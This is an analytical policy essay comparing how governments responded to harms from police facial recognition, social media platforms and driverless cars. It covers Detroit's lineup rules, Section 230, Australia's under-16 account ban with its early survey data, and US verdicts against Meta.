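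But the ruling leaves open what counts as corroboration. Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that officers who follow the warning by taking further steps can make an unreliable match worse. A lineup can have this effect. Normally, an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other people in the lineup do. Suppose witnesses pick guilty suspects 60% of the time and innocent ones 10% of the time. Of the 125 leads in the earlier example, they would confirm 57 of the 95 correct ones and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, so 5% of the confirmed suspects would be innocent.

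Now suppose witnesses pick the innocent suspects 40% of the time, because the software chose people who look like the culprit. The witnesses would then confirm 12 of the 30 wrong leads, and 17% of the confirmed suspects would be innocent. The detective cannot tell the difference, because in both cases a witness has agreed with the match.

### Detroit's narrow rule

Detroit's first policy on facial recognition, in 2019, barred arrests based on a match alone. But in February 2023, after a match and a lineup, its police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking and held her for 11 hours. The department blamed a detective's handling of the lineup and changed its procedures that August, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*.

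The city went further in June 2024 to settle Robert Williams's lawsuit. The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), requires police to have independent and reliable evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup. To get an arrest warrant, detectives now need evidence beyond the match and the lineup, such as DNA or phone records, and the approval of two supervisors.

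Other terms deal with earlier steps:

- Police may search only for suspects in violent crimes and serious home invasions, and only with still images. The 2019 policy already had a similar limit.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must both approve a lead before the detective receives it.
- The report on each lead must describe flaws in the probe image and any editing. It must also state how many other photos of the suggested person were in the database. If the software matched one photo of someone but missed five others, the match is less convincing.
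- A lineup may not use the photo that the search returned. The witness sees the photos one at a time and must not learn about the search.
- Prosecutors receive the search records in every case that leads to charges, so defence lawyers may obtain them too.

The police also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between 2017 and 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement for four years. By April 2026 the department had finished the audit, but it could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

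The rules seem to have made searches rare. Detroit police ran 115 searches in 2020, about 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and just one of those nine produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to the new policies.

No new wrongful arrest in Detroit has come to light since the settlement, but that is weak evidence that the lineup rules work. If Detroit ran about 100 searches a year from 2019 to 2023, its three known wrongful arrests amount to one in about 170 searches. At that rate, there would have been an 80% chance of no wrongful arrests in the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 even without the new rules. The city may have avoided new cases so far mostly because it runs so few searches.

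The new rules are still a good response, because they address how the known errors occurred and let police use a strong lead in a murder case. But Detroit knew by 2020 that a match followed by a lineup could lead to the arrest of an innocent person, and it could easily have required other evidence then. It underreacted by waiting until after Woodruff's arrest to do so.

Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. Other places have been slower still, and Maryland's 2024 law did not specify what police must do after a match. A statement quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) calls Kimberlee Williams's arrest a predictable result of that failure. But she went to jail three years before the law passed. The gap could still allow another case like hers.

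### Repeals and workarounds

Some places that banned facial recognition soon relaxed their bans. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, then allowed it again in 2022. The new law required software that had scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests, and it prohibited police from arresting someone on the basis of a match alone. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and partly lifted the ban in July 2022, during a rise in violent crime.

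Shifts in attention helped produce the bans and then helped undo them, as crime became more salient than surveillance. Neither reversal required new evidence that the software had become safe. The reversals could still be right, because each useful lead is worth more when a city has more murders to solve, and that changes the balance between harms and benefits.

New Orleans had a looser rule, a 2022 ordinance that limited facial recognition to particular investigations after a crime. According to the entry on New Orleans in the AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*, police still reportedly received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private camera network, without having to run any searches themselves, and the alerts led to dozens of arrests.

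Milwaukee's police borrowed other agencies' facial recognition software for at least two or three years without an internal policy and without the city's oversight commission knowing, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin. At a public meeting on 5 February 2026, commissioners learned that the department was still using the technology while a policy was being drafted (News From The States' *Public outcry over facial recognition technology*). Every member of the public who spoke opposed the technology. The next day, Police Chief Jeffrey Norman banned all use of it by the department.

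Concealment mattered in Milwaukee, much as it had in California's suspension of Cruise. A commission that does not know about searches cannot check whether they are accurate or lawful. But one commissioner, Bree Spencer, said public opposition alone would have decided the matter for her "even if FRT was the best thing ever" (WUWM, *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*, 2026).

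The chief made the ban by internal directive, so he or a successor could withdraw it without a vote. The ban was still in place in September, when *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) found that cases involving earlier searches were still going through the courts. Elsewhere the technology was spreading. *A city's push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate* (Mcmurray, 2026) reported in June that Kansas City, Missouri, planned to put facial recognition cameras on its buses.

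A ban on a police department's own searches therefore does not cover other agencies, private camera networks or mailing lists like the one used to identify Kimberlee Williams. A rule about what police may do with a match would cover all of them, provided officers have to disclose where their leads came from.

### What accuracy tests can and cannot settle

The best-known accuracy tests come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photos. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched photos of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white faces, though the most accurate ones had much smaller gaps. In the latest tests, the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks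 lawsuit from Florida man*.

That weakens the argument that the technology is inevitably biased. Police searches could still be inaccurate, because a department may use an older or weaker algorithm, and a blurred still from a ceiling camera is harder to match than a mugshot. Even better software can't identify a culprit who is not in the database.

Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black. Biased software is one possible reason, and another is whom police search for. In Detroit, all but four of the people in the images police ran through the software in 2020 were Black, as were all nine in 2025. Software that was equally accurate for all races would therefore still have made nearly all of its mistakes there on Black people. The three known cases in Detroit can't show whether the algorithm was biased, but Black residents have a fair reason to object either way, because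 its errors mostly harm them.

There is much less evidence about the benefits. Detroit police told BridgeDetroit that they have no figures on how often a search has led to an arrest or conviction, although the department had spent almost $2.4 million on the technology by 2022. About 60% of the 115 searches in 2020, or 69, produced a possible match. Detroit had more than 10,000 violent crimes that year, so even if every match had solved a case, the searches would have solved fewer than 1% of them. An effect that small would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in crime from year to year.

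Crime rates in cities with and without facial recognition are also hard to compare because police often buy new technology when crime is rising. They may buy cameras or hire detectives at the same time, so a later fall in crime could have several causes. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar cases with and without a search, if departments recorded what each search returned, what other evidence detectives found and how the case ended. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the number of searches, the crimes and the leads, but not what happened next.

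### For and against a ban

Some opponents would ban police facial recognition even if it never made a mistake. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, told Mehrotra in 2019 that his greatest worry was that the technology would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". A government that could identify every face on every camera could find out who attended a protest, visited a clinic or met a journalist. People might avoid lawful activities for fear of being identified. On this view, better accuracy increases the danger, and rules about lineups do not address it.

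When Milwaukee banned facial recognition, the head of its police union said that victims were waiting for justice and that the tool might have helped them, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. Michigan State Police argue that without it, examiners would have to compare images by hand, which is slower and leaves the public at greater risk. Human comparison is not obviously safer, since in several of the wrongful arrests an officer looked at both photos and agreed with the software. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2019 for safeguards instead of bans.

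The two sides are often arguing about different uses of facial recognition. Searching for one murder suspect with a still image does little to help a government track the public, and Detroit's rules reduce the risk of a wrongful arrest. Live recognition scans everyone who walks past a camera, nearly all of whom are innocent, so the objection to mass surveillance fully applies. The police have a stronger case for still-image searches, but the public can't check the benefits when departments don't record results. Detroit bans live use and allows restricted searches of still images, which seems to fit the arguments on each side better than a total ban or general permission.

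Opponents reply that limits on use are hard to enforce and easy to loosen once police have the software and the photos. What happened in New Orleans is evidence that they are hard to enforce. San Francisco is a partial counterexample, because it later relaxed its rules on police cameras and drones but kept its ban on facial recognition, as the San Francisco Administrative Code shows.

Europe also has separate rules for live recognition. In January 2020 the European Commission was considering a ban of up to five years in public places, which Google's chief executive welcomed and Microsoft's president opposed. The EU's 2024 AI Act is less strict. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed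 serious crimes. Police normally need advance approval from a judge or an independent authority, and a country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. The Act has no equivalent ban on searches of recorded images.

British police began using live facial recognition without a law written for it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court did not forbid the technology, and police forces expanded its use under more detailed policies. The government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework only in December 2025.

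City bans in the United States don't bind federal agencies. A city can stop its own officers from running searches and refuse to share its photos, but only Congress or the courts can limit federal agents' use of facial recognition. In 2025, immigration agents began using a phone app to identify people by their faces during street encounters. In February 2026, the group Protect Democracy sued the Department of Homeland Security, alleging that it had used facial recognition unlawfully. Milwaukee's police referred to "national circumstances" when they announced their ban that month.

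## Why did social media see years of little regulation and then sudden bans?

American cities can ban their police from using facial recognition, but they have very little say over what appears on Facebook or Instagram. Congress also left social media companies largely alone for decades, even after scandals that filled the news for weeks. On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring ten platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Other governments announced similar plans before anyone knew whether the rule worked.

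### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards and so acted like a publisher. This made services safer in court if they moderated nothing. Congress removed this incentive not to moderate in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its main clause bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and another clause protects platforms that remove material in good faith.

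If someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook, even if Facebook knew about the post and left it up. This protection does not cover federal crimes, copyright claims or what a company writes itself. It overrides conflicting state laws, so states could not easily make platforms liable on their own.

Section 230 let small websites host strangers' comments without checking each one. It also often led courts to dismiss cases against platforms before lawyers could demand internal documents, as they usually can when suing a manufacturer, so outsiders relied heavily on leaks. Repealing Section 230 would not have made platforms liable for everything people disliked, because most hateful or misleading posts are legal in the United States and the companies also have what PBS calls a "First Amendment shield".

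### Three scandals and no federal law

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz app, and Facebook's rules at the time let the app collect data on their friends too. Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million people. *The Guardian* had reported part of the story in December 2015, to little effect.

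Senators proposed several privacy bills after the 2018 reports about Cambridge Analytica, but Congress passed none of them. California did pass a privacy law that June. Campaigners there already had a proposal and were gathering signatures to put it on the ballot before the scandal broke, while Congress had nothing comparable ready. There is little evidence that Cambridge Analytica's profiles changed many votes, so the scandal was a weaker case for new election rules than for new privacy rules.

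Facebook was linked to far worse harm in Myanmar. From August 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh and killed thousands. In March 2018 the head of a United Nations fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. Activists had warned Facebook about hate speech there for years, yet Reuters found that in early 2015 the company had only two people reviewing posts in Burmese.

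Facebook removed the army chief's account a year after the expulsions began, hired more Burmese speakers and admitted that it had done too little. Members of Congress asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about Myanmar, but no American law followed, and hardly anyone proposed one. Myanmar was the deadliest of the three scandals but drew the weakest legislative response, probably in part because its victims could not vote in the United States.

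In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and Congress. On one slide, company researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and a survey like this can't establish cause. But the documents did show that the company had evidence of possible harm that parents and regulators could not see.

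Senators responded with the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have given platforms a legal duty to protect minors. Opponents feared that companies would try to avoid liability by removing lawful material, such as advice for gay and transgender teenagers. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, almost three years after the leak. The House of Representatives did not vote on it before the session ended, so it expired.

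### A record fine

The main federal penalty for the Cambridge Analytica affair came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. According to the FTC, this was almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty anyone had imposed before. Facebook also had to set up a privacy committee on its board, and Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying.

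Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it let Facebook keep collecting data for targeted advertising and gave its executives immunity for past violations. The fine equalled about a month of the company's revenue. Facebook's share price rose when news of the amount leaked, which suggests investors had expected worse.

The majority replied that a court would probably have given the FTC less. That is plausible, because the United States had no general privacy law, and the FTC could fine Facebook only because the company had broken an earlier order. The FTC used its weak powers forcefully in the settlement, but Congress could have strengthened those powers and did not, so the underreaction was mostly Congress's. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then renamed Meta, of violating the new order too, which Meta disputed.

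### Two laws passed in a hurry

Congress did act quickly on sex trafficking. Backpage, a classified advertising site, carried advertisements for commercial sex, including some placed by traffickers selling children. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Backpage from victims' lawsuits. A Senate investigation then found that the site had edited advertisements to hide signs that the people in them were underage. In April 2018 President Trump signed FOSTA, a law that removed Section 230's protection in certain trafficking cases and made it a crime to run a website to promote prostitution.

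Federal agents had seized Backpage five days earlier, under laws that already existed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once in almost three years. They told the GAO that the law was still new and that older statutes worked well. No victim had yet won damages under the provision. The GAO also found that the market had moved to sites hosted abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence. The seizure of Backpage contributed heavily to that move.

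Websites reacted far more strongly than prosecutors did. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements two days after the Senate vote. *Erased* (2020), by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, surveyed 98 sex workers recruited online. About 72% reported more financial instability after FOSTA and the seizure of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Many had used such sites to screen clients before meeting them. The sample was small and not random, and the survey can't separate the effect of the law from that of the seizure.

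FOSTA's aim of letting victims sue a company that knowingly profited from trafficking was reasonable. Its criminal provision is harder to defend, even given what Congress knew in 2018. The Justice Department had warned that parts of the bill could make prosecutions harder, and sex workers had warned that they would lose a way to screen clients. Because the provision has led to few prosecutions to weigh against those harms, it looks like an overreaction.

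Australia acted even faster after the Christchurch attack. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. The company removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day, including about 300,000 that had got past its filters. Twenty days after the attack, Australia's parliament passed a law against "abhorrent violent material". A company that does not remove such material "expeditiously" can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover.

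The Australian Senate passed the bill on the day it first saw the text, about six weeks before a national election. The law does not define "expeditiously", and lawyers warned that companies might delete footage of war crimes to be safe, despite exceptions for journalism and research. Prosecutors seem never to have used it against a major platform, which may mean that companies complied or that the law added little. When a gunman streamed an attack in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, Twitch stopped the stream within two minutes of the first shots. But platforms had many reasons to improve by then, and nobody has isolated the law's effect. Its known downsides are also small, so the law looks more hasty and symbolic than harmful.

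### Six years from a death to a law

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. Her family found that Instagram and other services had shown her a lot of material about suicide and self-harm. Her father described this publicly in January 2019, and within weeks Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm. That April the British government proposed a legal duty of care for platforms.

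The inquest did not hear the evidence until September 2022. Molly had saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram in her last six months, and 2,100 of them concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content".

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, almost six years after her death and under the fourth prime minister since the original proposal. Platforms must assess and reduce risks to children, and the regulator can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The duties to protect children took effect 21 months later, in July 2025.

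Some of the delay improved the law. Ministers dropped a duty on material that was legal but harmful to adults after free speech objections, and added a way for coroners to obtain a dead child's data, which Molly's family had struggled to get. But six years is a large part of a childhood, and even this careful law did not settle how to regulate children's use of social media. In June 2026, less than a year after the children's duties began, the British government announced plans to stop platforms from serving under-16s at all.

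### How Australia came to ban accounts for under-16s

Several pressures, rather than a single incident, led to Australia's law. In his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media were damaging teenagers' mental health. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* credits the book with prompting action. Bereaved parents campaigned for a minimum age, newspapers ran a campaign called "Let Them Be Kids", and the premier of South Australia drew up a state ban before the national government adopted the idea. Both main parties supported the national ban, with an election due within months.

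The government introduced its bill on 21 November 2024 and parliament passed it eight days later. A Senate committee gave the public one day to comment. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), a medical journal editorial, links the ban to a government-commissioned survey that researchers did after the vote, so it can't have informed the decision. In that survey, about 70% of children aged 10 to 15 had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour.

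Australia's law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies choose their own methods, such as estimating age from a selfie, but may not rely only on the age a user declares. Children and parents face no penalties (Department of Infrastructure, *Social media minimum age*). Children can still watch public videos without logging in.

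The maximum fine was originally A$49.5 million. The government has since doubled it, to A$109.2 million at current rates, and given the regulator power to demand internal documents and question current and former employees, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026).

### What the first year of data shows

Australia's eSafety Commissioner announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports more than 300,000 further accounts by March and notes that these figures count accounts, not children. Australia has about 2 million children aged 10 to 15. In surveys, the share of these children with an account fell by about 10 percentage points, or roughly 200,000 children. Most of the 5 million accounts must have been spares, dormant accounts or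 accounts that children soon replaced.

Two studies are based on children's own answers. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares survey answers from just before the ban with answers from about three months after it. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 teenagers over a similar period.

| Measure | Before the ban | Early 2026 |
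|---|---|---|
| Aged 10–15 with an account (eSafety) | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Aged 10–15 using a platform, with or without an account (eSafety) | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Aged 8–15 with an account, according to parents (eSafety) | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent use (eSafety) | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Daily use, ages 14–15 (Barnes and colleagues) | 78% | 69% |
| Daily use, over 16 (Barnes and colleagues) | 80% | 89% |

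Parents reported a much larger fall in accounts than children did. The surveys covered different ages, but parents also became less aware of what their children were doing, so the children's answers are probably closer to the truth.

Few children needed elaborate workarounds to stay on social media. About half of those who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. 18% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly, and 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. Some platforms let children repeat an age check until they passed. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, between 15% and 19% used a fake account and up to 11% used a private browser.

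Barnes and colleagues also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. If the ban worked, social media use should be clearly lower just below the age limit, but they found no reliable gap. This is only weak evidence that the ban failed, because they had planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use and could easily have missed one of 10 or 15. Daily use fell among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose among older teenagers, which may be an early sign of a modest effect.

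Later figures are less complete. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites data published in August showing that teenagers' TikTok use fell by one percentage point. Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in the first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, but this is another count of accounts.

Some attitudes changed more than behaviour did. The share of children who said that most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer felt that those without it were missing out. Supporters of the ban had hoped for this shift, because children lose touch with friends if they leave a platform alone but not if their whole class leaves with them. Children also spent more time on messaging services and online games, and some moved to Pinterest and other platforms.

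Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65% thought the ban had not affected them. A few felt less connected, while others felt safer or under less pressure. These answers are weak evidence about whether leaving social media improves mental health, because so few children left. eSafety scheduled its 12-month survey for November and December 2026 and a final one for late 2027.

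Enforcement has been slow. In March 2026 eSafety announced investigations of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and aimed to decide on action by mid-year. In October the communications minister said the regulator was preparing to take all five to court, but it had not yet filed a case. To win, eSafety must prove that a company failed to take reasonable steps, which involves examining what else the company could have done and at what cost. Within days Meta also faced a class action over alleged harm to Australian children (de Guzman, 2026, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*). Courts were due to hear challenges to the law itself in November (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*).

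Other governments have acted without waiting for any of this. Besides the British plan, France's National Assembly has passed a bill with an age limit of 15. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have also moved towards similar laws, and Denmark, Poland, Slovenia and Malaysia have considered them.

### American juries find a way around Section 230

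In the United States, the strongest recent action has come from courts. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains in a briefing that it deliberately sued Meta over its own conduct in designing its products, rather than as a publisher, so Section 230 did not block the case. The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a penalty of $375 million.

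Fortune (2026) called the amount a tiny fraction of Meta's $201 billion revenue in 2025, and it equals about 16 hours of that revenue. The next phase of the case may matter more. The court had split the trial in two (New Mexico Courts, 2026), with a judge deciding in the second part whether Meta had created a public nuisance. In August he ruled that it had and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. Most of that, $420 million, is for treating young people, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

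He also ordered changes to the products for five years, including monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications and tighter controls on adults who contact minors, according to FOX Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*. Meta said it would appeal.

The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a lawsuit by a young woman known as Kaley, who said the design of Instagram and YouTube had made her addicted to them as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The sum is trivial for either company, but the trial was a test case for well over a thousand similar claims in California.

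In June the judge denied a new trial and rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 protected them (Insurance Journal, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (Fortune, 2026). The higher courts will have to decide whether a feature such as endless scrolling counts as product design or as publishing other people's posts. If they decide it is publishing, much of the litigation could fail.

A verdict about one person is also weak evidence about the average teenager. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, and it could be right about her even if most children use the same apps without harm. Meta argues that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). That is a reasonable caution about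 population trends, but it doesn't refute a claim about one user.

### How large is the effect on teenagers?

Researchers broadly agree that heavy users of social media report somewhat worse mental health on average, but they disagree about how large the difference is and whether social media causes it. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06.

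Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) objected that this average hid the problem by mixing social media with television and girls with boys. In *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use Is Linked to Poor Mental Health*, they looked at girls' social media use alone and found associations of roughly 0.11 to 0.24. An association of 0.2 explains about 4% of the variation, ten times Orben and Przybylski's figure. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) still describe the associations found in research reviews as small.

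These numbers don't show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. *Social Media and Mental Health*, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), provides better evidence by using the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). The sceptical psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments, many of which asked people to cut down on social media, and found an average effect of 0.088, which he could not reliably distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch reply that some of the experiments were too short, since people may feel worse for the first few days after quitting.

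The two estimates are almost identical, so the argument is largely about how much such a small effect matters. Suppose that 10% of teenagers have depression and that leaving social media improves everyone's mental health by 0.09 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the share with depression would fall to about 8.5%. If every Australian aged 10 to 15 who used the platforms stopped, about 25,000 fewer would have depression. If only as many stopped as eSafety's surveys suggest, about 1,300 fewer would.

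This calculation relies on studies of students and adults, and younger children may react differently. It also leaves out the benefit of a whole group leaving together, which experiments on individuals can't measure. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research suggesting that starting later may help, though parents and schools may matter as much as restrictions. Policymakers also have to weigh any gain against what children lose. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* found that more than three quarters of the teenagers it studied in Bradford, England, used social media to connect with friends, while nearly half reported negative experiences.

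### Correction or overshoot?

The longest neglect and the first ban came from different countries, so the bans fit a pattern of neglect followed by overcorrection less well than they seem to. The US Congress passed no general law on children's social media use in the decade after Cambridge Analytica's methods first made the news. Australia had had an online safety regulator since 2015 and had repeatedly strengthened its powers before taking the large new step of introducing the first ban. However, neither country had done much about how platforms keep children scrolling.

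Supporters of the ban can fairly say that conclusive evidence would take many years and that companies had kept some of the best data to themselves. A small average effect could still mean thousands of ill children, and a minimum age is easy to raise, lower or repeal. Opponents reply that a correlation is not enough reason for governments to cut millions of children off from social media, including isolated ones who find friends there. Age checks also make adults hand over personal data, and a 14-year-old who claims to be 16 may lose the protections that platforms give younger users.

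Parliament's haste is the hardest part to defend. The law gave companies a year to prepare, so Parliament could have held a few months of hearings and kept the same start date, with almost no harm to children. The delay would also have let members see the results of the government's own trial of age-checking technology, which had not finished. Hearings could have explored the main practical problem since then, which is that platforms often don't check ages.

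It is harder to judge whether the response was proportionate. The ban may turn out to be too broad as written, but as companies apply it, most children who had accounts have kept them, so its benefits and harms so far are probably both small. In a commentary quoted by Psychiatric News, the researcher Amrit Kaur Purba writes that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". The early surveys haven't found the harms that would make the ban an overreaction, and too many children are still on the platforms to call it a success.

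Countries now copying the ban have less excuse for moving early than Australia had. They could wait for the 12-month results and lose little, since a ban that worked no better than Australia's would keep few children off the platforms in the meantime. They could also require some of the design changes that the New Mexico judge ordered, such as limits on notifications, and measure the effects. There is little evidence for those changes yet either, but teenagers could still talk to their friends, and platforms could test the changes on some users before applying them to everyone.

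## What best explains the difference between strong and weak responses?

Federal investigators linked Autopilot to 14 deaths in frontal crashes, but drivers could still use it. California closed its freeways to Waymo's driverless cars days after incidents that injured nobody. Something other than the amount of harm must explain the stronger response to Waymo.

The table compares nine cases. The time to first action runs from the first known incident to the first order, penalty, recall or rule change, unless the table gives another starting point. An investigation alone does not count as action.

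| Case | Severity | Incidents | Could officials stop use by order? | Clear cause? | Who would lose the product? | Candour | Exposure measured? | Time to first action | Did the measure last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Arizona | 1 death | 1 | Yes | Not yet | Few riders (test cars) | No known concealment | Roughly | 8 days | Yes, Uber left the state |
| Cruise, California | 1 serious injury | 1 | Yes | Partly | Local riders | Poor, according to the DMV | Yes | 22 days | Yes, until GM ended the service |
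| Baidu, China | No reported injuries | 1 outage, about 100 cars | Yes | No | Riders in Wuhan | Unknown | Not publicly | Within about 4 weeks | No, permits resumed by July |
| Waymo, California | No reported injuries | Over a dozen by June, 4 cars in November | Yes | Yes | Freeway riders | Fairly good | Yes, but not in construction zones | 6 days from 5 November | Still in force on 20 November |
| Tesla Autopilot, US | 14 deaths in frontal crashes | 467 relevant crashes | Only after finding a defect | After long study | About 2 million owners | Late and redacted reports | No | 7½ years | Yes, but Autopilot stayed on |
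| Facial recognition, San Francisco | No known local harm | 0 | Yes, in city departments | No failure to explain | Police | Not applicable | No | No incident to count from | Yes, since 2019 |
| Facial recognition, Detroit | 3 wrongful arrests | 3 known | Yes | Yes | Police | Mixed | Searches counted | About 4 years | Yes, so far |
| Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, US | Data on up to 87 million people | 1 | No | Yes | Most American adults | Poor | No | 16 months from the 2018 reports | Yes, but no federal privacy law followed |
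| Under-16 accounts, Australia | Disputed | No single incident | Not before the new law | Disputed | About 1 million children | Companies withheld data | Partly | No incident to count from | In force, weakly enforced |

### Severity, cause and exposure

The severity and number of incidents are the worst predictors of how strong the response was. Baidu's robotaxi outage trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026), and China froze permits nationwide within about a month. Detroit police wrongly arrested three people and took about four years to change their lineup procedures. The robotaxi regulators may have been right to act on near misses, but they weren't reacting to the number of people hurt.

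A clear cause doesn't predict a fast response either. Arizona and China acted before anyone had established what went wrong, while Detroit responded slowly even though it knew by 2020 how its wrongful arrests had happened. Uncertainty may even speed up a response, because an official who doesn't know the cause of a crash can't rule out that every other car has the same fault.

Good data on exposure, such as miles driven, make a response easier to judge, but there is little sign that they shaped the decisions. California collects mileage from robotaxi companies, yet the DMV's statements on Cruise and Waymo did not estimate how many crashes human drivers would cause over the same miles. At most, the lack of mileage data gave NHTSA a reason not to ban Autopilot.

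### The power to stop a product first

Every order in the table that stopped or restricted a product within about a month came from officials who could act without first proving a defect. NHTSA could force a recall, but only after building a case. The important difference is therefore who has to prove their case while the product is in use, not whether the regulator has any power. Permit systems put the burden of proof on the company, and so did Arizona's order, although Uber had not needed a permit.

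Legislatures can also act quickly. Australia passed its law on violent videos 20 days after the Christchurch attack, though that law did not take a product away from anyone.

Officials who have the power to stop a product don't always use it. Detroit's police chief could have halted face searches at any time in those four years. California also left Waymo's permits in place after many of the company's cars stalled in San Francisco in December 2025, an outage that Semafor compares to Baidu's. Two governments with similar powers responded very differently to the same kind of failure, although the California outage was less dramatic and happened during a large power cut.

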